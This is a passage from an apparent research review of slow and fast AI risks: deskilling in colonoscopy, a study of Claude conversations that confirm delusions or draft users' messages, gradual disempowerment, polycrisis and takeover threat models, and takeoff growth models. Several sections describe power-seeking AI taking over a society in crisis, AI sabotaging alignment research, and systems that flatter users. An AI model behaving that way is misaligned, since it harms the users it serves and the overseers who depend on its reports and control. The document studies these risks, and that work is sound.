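Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, directly tested whether doctors are less skilled after they stop using AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The study measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share did not change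 significantly, going from 28.3 percent before AI to 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, but the before and after rates were almost the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Mori is an author of both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' findings may be compatible, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss is real but temporary. But their results can't rule out a small lasting loss, and the two studies used different software and counted different things.

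A third study makes even a temporary loss less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at a single centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve anyway over so long a period, which could hide a loss. AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six doctors.

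The Polish result has had far more influence than this record justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The Polish result is a reason to run better trials, and perhaps to have doctors occasionally work without the software.

### Dependence in ordinary use

Losing a skill does not always leave people worse off. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but with GPS they hardly need to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Who's in Charge?* to distinguish lost skill from what they call disempowerment, in which people hold false beliefs, make judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Disempowerment is closer to the loss of influence that the amplification claim is about.

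Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They and two outside researchers used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that *could* disempower the user, such as ones in which Claude confirms a delusion, passes judgment on the user's partner, or writes every message the user sends to a lover.

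Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

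Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, sometimes by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had drafted, and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, since people who regret something rarely return to tell the chatbot. But a user who believes in a conspiracy may well have believed in it before using Claude, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without Claude. The ratings are also rough. When tested against human raters, the model was within one level of them on a four-level scale more than 95 percent of the time, which is a lenient standard.

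The researchers found that most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. They saw only single conversations, so they can't say whether anyone recovered later. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval ratings have long helped to train chatbots, so this is measured evidence that a proxy used in training can reward the wrong thing. The finding doesn't show how much the ratings changed Claude's behaviour.

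### Institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the boldest claim about institutions, by which they mean things like the rule of law, universities and a free press. They argue that such institutions work because the people inside them have roles and rules, can adapt to new circumstances, and keep the public's confidence in their decisions. They claim that AI erodes these strengths by weakening expertise, cutting short the deliberation that decisions need, and isolating people from one another.

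Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* argues that AI usually does its damage while working exactly as intended, so no one has to misuse it. The paper concludes that without rules to limit AI's spread, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

The essay's mechanisms are plausible. A judge who signs what a machine drafts may well stop reasoning through cases, and junior lawyers who never draft anything may not become good judges. But the essay makes a legal and social argument based on how AI systems are designed, and it doesn't measure how much any institution has weakened. A study could compare courts or newsrooms that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, and count errors, successful appeals or corrections. Without some such comparison, it is hard to separate AI's effects from those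 of other problems institutions face. A piece on the essay in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that public trust in institutions has fallen in the polls year after year. Chatbots can't have started that decline, because much of it came before them.

A few measurements come closer to what Hartzog and Silbey have in mind. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, that followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the mathematics trial, suspects that teachers let AI replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, and that the results were not good enough. If he is right, teachers' use of AI can harm students who never used it, and an experiment on individual users would not measure that harm.

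AI may also reduce trust between people. *PAUSE* cites a 2023 experiment on email replies in which AI made the messages more polished, but people who suspected it had been used trusted the sender less. When any message might come from a machine, people who write their own messages lose some credibility too. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports that the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a software team's fading shared understanding of its own program, which could happen even if no member's own thinking got worse.

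The measured harms fall far short of a collapse of the rule of law. The findings make the first step of the amplification claim more credible for schools and workplaces, but they are too few and too small to support a forecast for whole societies.

### Do stronger systems do more harm?

No study answers this question. None of these researchers gave comparable people weaker and stronger versions of the same assistant and then tested them without it. Comparing separate trials doesn't fill the gap, as the results do not line up with the strength of the model:

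| Trial | Assistant | Later results without AI, against people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, plain | 17 percent lower grades |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, as a tutor | little or no loss |
| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o | 0.28 standard deviations higher at once, 0.21 after a week |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5 | 0.20 standard deviations lower |

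The tasks and the people differ too much for the table to show a trend. The first two rows are the most informative because they used the same model. The tutor helped students more than twice as much during practice but did far less harm afterwards. A more useful assistant is therefore not always more damaging, and what its makers instruct it to do can matter more than how capable it is.

In the fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so a more capable model could not have increased the harm by giving more tempting answers. But such a model could give better answers on tasks that current models still get wrong, such as a difficult diagnosis or a year-long research project. If those answers tempted people too, the loss might spread to skills that they now have to practise.

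Stronger or cheaper systems might also do more harm because people would use them more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. The experiment set the cost of help, but players chose whether to ask for it, so part of the second result may come from weaker players needing more help.

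Anthropic's records come closest to showing how harm changes as models improve. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had sent feedback on, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was clearest after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed over the year, and users may have come to trust AI with more personal questions. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to any particular model from these data.

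The second step of the amplification claim, that harm grows with capability, therefore still rests mainly on theory. Researchers could test part of it without much difficulty by repeating the Turkish trial with an old model in some classrooms and a new one in others, keeping the instructions the same, and examining the students again a year later.

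## Can slow harms add up to a catastrophe without a fast takeoff?

Slow harms could in principle add up to a catastrophe without a fast takeoff, and researchers have described at least three ways this might happen. Small harms might weaken society until a single shock brings it down, make each other harder to deal with, or remove institutions' reasons to serve people. All three accounts are theoretical, and the harms measured so far are much too small to confirm them.

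They still pose a problem for the amplification claim, which holds only if people can correct gradual harms in time when progress is slow.

### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh proposes that smaller disruptions could build up and wear away society's resilience until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. She calls this accumulative risk and compares it to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up. Most writers on existential catastrophe have instead imagined a decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control.

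She borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, and describes four stages. First, a disturbance begins, perhaps as a fault in one AI model. It then spreads to connected systems, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated trades. Next, it grows because other systems build on the faulty output or its effects feed back on themselves. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

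Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military. AI takes over routine office work, and most of the gains go to people who can already afford to adapt. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond by watching them more closely, which weakens democracy. Armies adopt AI, which changes the balance of power between states and the kinds of AI that researchers develop. Trouble in any of these areas makes the others harder to manage.

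She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake and personalised propaganda is so widespread that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

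While these harms continue, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause a financial crash, and riots follow. After years of fakes and propaganda, people are too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

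A healthier society might have survived the same attack. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a society can survive any shock up to size 10. Each year, gradual harm lowers that limit by one point and repair raises it by half a point. After eight years the limit is 6, so a shock of size 7, which the society could have survived at the start, destroys it. In Kasirzadeh's account, the most a society can lose and still recover (M) shrinks as harm builds up, whereas M was fixed in the inequality h × T < M.

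The scenario's ending is harder to accept than its build-up, because people have rebuilt after past civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, perhaps leaving no healthy region able to help the others. But it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and if they could, the collapse would be a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

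Kasirzadeh also anticipates the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that regulators should watch for damage accumulating across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. That would help if regulators knew which thresholds to look for, but she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work and suggests using simulations to refine the hypothesis.

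### When one harm blocks the response to another

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a related worry in a form that is easier to argue with, because it separates three claims:

- **Harms.** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- **Interaction.** Together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe.** The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, which Bales, following the philosopher Toby Ord, understands as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

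Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve attention, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. Bales also sets aside most of AI's benefits, such as better defence against hackers, to focus on the worst cases, so readers can't use the paper to judge how likely those cases are.

The claim about harms is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. But such harms can be serious and still fall far short of a catastrophe. The WannaCry cyberattack, for instance, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Whether the harms add up to a catastrophe therefore depends almost entirely on how they interact and what they lead to.

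Bales suggests four ways some harms could weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can produce a group of ambitious people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it, and the resulting conflict weakens the state. Dealing with one harm uses up resources needed for another, as when Covid's peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves, for example by using a private hospital when an accident shuts the public one, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to. And disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

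One harm can make another more damaging by weakening society's ability to respond. Suppose two harms would each do 100 units of damage if nobody responded, and a working society prevents 80 percent of it. The total damage is then 40 units. If the first harm disrupts society so badly that it can prevent only half the damage, the total rises to 100, even though neither harm has become more severe at its source. The response lag T in the amplification claim can therefore grow as harm builds up, even if AI progress is slow.

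Interactions between harms can also help. Bales mentions that a dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI carefully, which would reduce other harms. He expects the damaging interactions to dominate in a scenario where things go dramatically wrong, but that is nearly true by definition. There is little evidence about whether they would dominate in practice.

Bales describes three routes to existential catastrophe. The first is extreme concentration of power. Autocrats could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to control their populations, and weakened institutions might fail to stop them. The autocrats could then use that power to stay in charge for a very long time.

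Another route is what Bales calls systemic control loss. Companies and governments that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. Many of these systems pursue the interests of one group, or a proxy such as GDP. To show how proxies can fail, Bales imagines a researcher who raises their citation count by publishing papers with errors, which other people then cite in corrections. Systemic control loss closely resembles Christiano's story of a world that gets what it measures. It also has an advantage over Kasirzadeh's ending because it explains why control would be hard to regain, since a group that gave up AI would fall behind the groups that kept it.

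Finally, AI systems that seek power might find it easier to take over a society already in crisis. They could succeed with less ability if people had already handed them most important decisions, and a divided society might not notice the danger or agree on how to respond. In this case gradual harm makes an abrupt catastrophe more likely, so accumulative and decisive risks are not entirely separate.

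### Institutions that no longer need people

The fullest account of how people could lose control without anyone seizing it comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
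3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a problem in one can worsen the others. Wealth can buy political influence, for example, and political influence can bring more wealth.
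6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence what happens. They might even be unable to keep themselves alive.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which may be part of why they look after people, though people tend to credit elections and laws. Similarly, a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. It is hard to know how much of people's influence comes from being needed, because no society has ever been able to do without them.

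The nearest precedent may be the *rentier state*, a country whose government gets most of its income from something like oil and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments are often less accountable to their people. AI could put many more governments in this position if machines produced most of the wealth. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Other countries with strong institutions might get through AI in the same way, but Norway still needs its citizens to work, and a country where machines produced most of the wealth might not.

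Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks even though they may be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. People might happily tolerate relative disempowerment, which is part of the danger if it leads to the absolute kind.

Their argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, an idea that made people unable to work or look after themselves has tended to hold back any group that adopted it. If machines do the work, a society could adopt such ideas and still prosper economically, which would remove one check on harmful ideas.

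These claims are about whole societies, whereas the studies of chatbots concern individuals. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. If people working with AI systems produce more than people working alone, but their output no longer reflects their values, competition would favour those who use AI, and more and more important work would drift away from what people care about. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but researchers could look for it by comparing the choices people make at work with and without an assistant and checking which ones they stand by later.

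*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's gradual scenarios both include feedback that worsens the harm but none that holds it back.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson finds part of this convincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that most people could lose influence once nobody needs their work, but he doubts that *everyone* would, and thinks power is more likely to end up with a small number of people. Kulveit and others replied in the comments, and the exchange is useful because both sides give concrete examples.

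Davidson points out that if nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human beings and can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, or governments could tax the wages at more than half and give people the money. Human beings would still own the capital, though the world would be very unequal because only a small fraction of people own much of it.

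Kulveit replies that property is only as secure as the state that protects it, and that people can own income in name without having any say over it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of influence over what they collected and could spend it, but he no longer can. Davidson objects that property already depends entirely on the state, so this isn't new. One answer in the discussion is that someone who loses their savings today can still earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing else. This difference matters because most people depend on their wages.

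Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but he argues that people will still decide what sells as long as they have the money. He expects those who fall for addictive or manipulative content to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy people who are flourishing. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want to buy in the first place. He claims that anonymous accounts on X, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture. That is less reassuring if the owners mainly want clicks. People also don't always notice when something is bad for them. The Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied gave higher approval than usual to conversations with greater potential to disempower them.

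The sharpest disagreement is about the state. Davidson agrees that leaders who no longer need their citizens' work have less reason to look after them, but he doesn't see how the leaders themselves would lose power. A few countries and companies control the most advanced AI, so perhaps dozens of people would have to agree. If their AI systems were truthful, the leaders could simply ask whether they were about to lose control.

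Kulveit doubts that people who kept formal power would keep real power. The British state does much of its work in the king's name, but he has little control over it. Kulveit also thinks that presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they command them, so an AI system built to serve a government might do so without obeying any particular person in it. Another commenter objected that kings did not give up power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. If that is the right precedent, the loss of human control might look more like an ordinary AI takeover than a gradual process.

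The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Davidson believes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Kulveit disagrees if "aligned" means only that a system does what its developer wants and approves of. Every system could then obey its owner while competition between the owners led to an outcome none of them wanted. One of his co-authors imagines leaders who accept being rich and powerful for a century, knowing that their AI will take over afterwards. Once some leaders accept this deal, others may have to as well to keep up.

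The same co-author objects that Davidson treats the economy, culture and the state separately, whereas the paper argues that losses in one reinforce losses in the others. Davidson makes a good point in response, that all three start out serving people fairly well and so could reinforce each other in staying that way. Both patterns are possible, and neither side has a model showing which is more likely.

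Davidson guesses that an outcome where all humans are disempowered even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes "very rough" and wrote them after a couple of days with the paper, so the figure is best read as a sign of which way he leans. He also tried to build the strongest case against his own view, using a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete, customers prefer systems that flatter them, and people adopt ideologies that excuse handing over control. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

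Even if his guess is right, gradual harm is still dangerous. Bales counts lasting, extreme power concentration as a possible existential catastrophe in its own right. Whether a machine or a small elite held power might make little difference to the billions of people without it.

### What speed would have to add

None of the three accounts needs a fast takeoff. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario requires no "acute jumps in capabilities" and no single transformative advance. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends their argument with a simulation in which the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Such results, however, depend heavily on the rates the modeller chooses.

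Bales assumes that AI will speed up social change but that people will still be able to follow it, at least with help from AI tools and more agile institutions. He contrasts this with radical change over weeks, days or hours. A takeoff lasting a year or two falls between the two, so his model doesn't require one or clearly rule it out.

Speed matters in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, although the time axis of her diagram has no units. Companies deploy AI so rapidly from the late 2020s that workers have no time to move into new jobs. Nearly 40 percent of jobs disappear over roughly twelve years, an average of a little over 3 percent of the original total each year. That would be very hard on workers, but rapid deployment could cause it without any sudden leap in what AI can do.

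Kulveit and colleagues also treat speed as a secondary factor. Faster change leaves larger gaps in governance because rules fall further behind what AI is doing. It also gives societies less time to develop cultural "antibodies", the habits and norms that protect people from harmful ideas. In both cases, speed weakens the response to a harm that already exists.

Whether this amounts to amplification depends on how well societies are repairing the damage now. On the invented scale used earlier, harm lowered the limit by one point a year and repair restored half a point, so the limit fell from 10 to 6 in eight years. If a takeoff tripled the harm and repair stayed the same, the fall would take about a year and seven months, but the takeoff would only have hastened a collapse that was already coming. If repair had been restoring a full point a year, the limit would have stayed at 10 indefinitely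 without a takeoff. Tripling the harm would then have brought it down to 6 in two years, and the takeoff would have caused the collapse.

Accounts of gradual catastrophe mostly describe societies where damage accumulates, while the claim that a fast takeoff would make gradual harms catastrophic assumes that societies can recover if harms come slowly enough. Existing measurements aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. Some effects of social media seem to ease within weeks of people leaving it, which suggests that people can recover from them, but nobody has measured how quickly a court system or a free press recovers.

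A fast takeoff might cut a gradual catastrophe short. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI stays somewhat misaligned for years without seeking power. He doubts that this would last once millions of superintelligent systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be the more familiar danger of an AI takeover, or they might just have no motive to help and not be hiding it. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this lack of motive, though he allows that the partly misaligned state could persist.

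## How fast could AI capabilities grow?

If AI takes over all the research that improves AI, progress could become about ten times faster within a year and a half, provided that estimates from past research hold and nothing else gets in the way. The speedup could also fade quickly. Researchers can't yet rule out either outcome because they have only rough measurements of the quantities that determine which one happens.

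### AI that does AI research

In the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, AI systems help people write code, run experiments and train a better system, which then helps more with the next one. Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to manufacture.

The loop could add a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that the AI systems match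 human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would often duplicate one another's work and ideas tend to get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Researchers use takeoff models to estimate whether the growing workforce outweighs these effects.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for AI capability and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. A common model, which Ord (2026) examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

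dA/dt = kA^r.

The constant k sets the overall pace. It is unrelated to the factor k by which a takeoff speeds up harm. The exponent r determines how strongly current capability affects further growth. If r is 1, capability grows by the same percentage each year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, capability may keep rising, but the percentage gain shrinks. If r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps growing.

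Suppose k is 1 per year and A starts at 1. With r = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is the time in years. The table compares this with two lower exponents:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |

In the last column, capability becomes infinite after exactly two years, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The model could still fit well until growth hits some limit, and capability might rise very far before then.

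### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives the exponent from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The parameter λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they get in each other's way. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

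Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A measure its efficiency, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power, or *compute*. With C units of compute, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is the constant k in the growth equation, and the exponent is 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the labour gained from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

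Chan and colleagues, like several economists, use r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The exponent and the ratio both cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Using 2 as the exponent in the growth equation would predict a much faster explosion than the evidence implied. From here on, r means the ratio.

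Ord points out that this derivation describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because A measures how much work the systems do, not how clever they are. Real systems could improve in both ways, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### What the estimates of r show

The evidence in Chan and colleagues' paper comes mainly from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent interval is 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end is slightly above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The intervals for the other two subfields include values below 1. The data therefore weakly support acceleration after full automation.

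Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three subfields to find how quickly progress would accelerate. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 percent, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to halve the compute needed for training. The first nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and AI would advance as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

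λ is surprisingly high in this calculation. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's model. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That would still be fast, but it shows that the pace depends on more than r.

The data have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Compute also grew rapidly during the period they studied, and some inventions, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), help mainly at large scale. The estimates may therefore attribute to software some gains that also needed more compute, and r would be lower if compute stopped growing. But most estimates ignore improvements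 made after a model's main training, and including those would raise r.

### What else could slow it down

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but Chan and colleagues discuss several frictions that are not.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and nobody yet knows the limits of this method.

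Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. AI research offers similar feedback, while biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. A takeoff might therefore improve some abilities far more than others. Clicks and purchases also give quick feedback, unlike sound judgement, so uneven progress could widen the gap that Christiano describes between what is easy to measure and what people want.

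Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers work on them. A large training run can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently, but there is no direct evidence of how much time this would save.

### Weak links

Tasks that AI can't do may be a harder obstacle to overcome. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of the work in a research project instantaneous, while people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The project then goes ten times faster, and it can't speed up further unless the remaining tenth does. Economists call tasks that hold up the rest weak links, and have used the idea to argue that automation may raise economic growth much less than its most impressive results suggest.

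Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of AI research with weak links in it. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ the ease with which extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can go at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times as fast as it would with people alone. If σ is 0, nothing makes up for a missing task, and an AI that does 90 percent of tasks can speed up research by at most a factor of 10, as in the example. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the same AI could speed it up by a factor of about 370. Published values of σ range widely enough to include both cases, so weak links could be a tight limit or a very loose one.

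The limit also changes as AI learns to do more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to improve quickly enough in both *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

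Tadepalli calculates separate ratios for capability and efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The capability ratio is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency ratio is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs came from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

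Weak links were the less common obstacle. Limited capability alone prevented an explosion in 7 percent of simulations, and limited efficiency alone did so in 37 percent. That weakens the weak-links argument as applied to AI research, but the result depends on how Tadepalli measured capability. Tadepalli inferred the share of research AI can do from the length of the tasks it completes, and assumed that AI can do every task up to a certain length. On this assumption, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. A task that takes a person ten minutes but that AI does badly, such as deciding which of two projects to abandon, would not count as a weak link. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

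### The length of each cycle

Ord's main argument is about the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help them build its successor. In the growth equation, however, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one.

The earlier example with an exponent of 1.5 shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the gains arrive once every three months, and each gain depends on the capability at the start of the quarter. Capability is then 2.9 after a year instead of 4, and 6.1 after a year and a half instead of 16. After two years, when the continuous formula gives infinity, it is about 18. Growth still accelerates, and capability reaches about 1,700 by the end of the third year.

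A fixed generation time can't produce a vertical asymptote, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each raises capability by a finite amount. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers that they keep making faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling took at least a month, because a factory needed that long to make the chips, there would be no asymptote.

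Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. A developer can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines replace people in AI development, settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate, and then level off near some limit.

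None of this makes a takeoff safe. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve never changed. Whether such a speed-up lasts a year or two matters much more for the amplification claim than whether the equations contain an infinity.

### How much AI research has AI taken over?

Chan and colleagues cite figures Anthropic published in September 2026, according to which the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculates such shares by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain or whether any are weak links.

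OpenAI has also said, in a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. This shows how widely its staff use AI, but not how much research AI does without them. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days to complete.

Automation doesn't necessarily speed up progress, since AI may take over work that wasn't limiting it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests this more directly. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and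 a half, based on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

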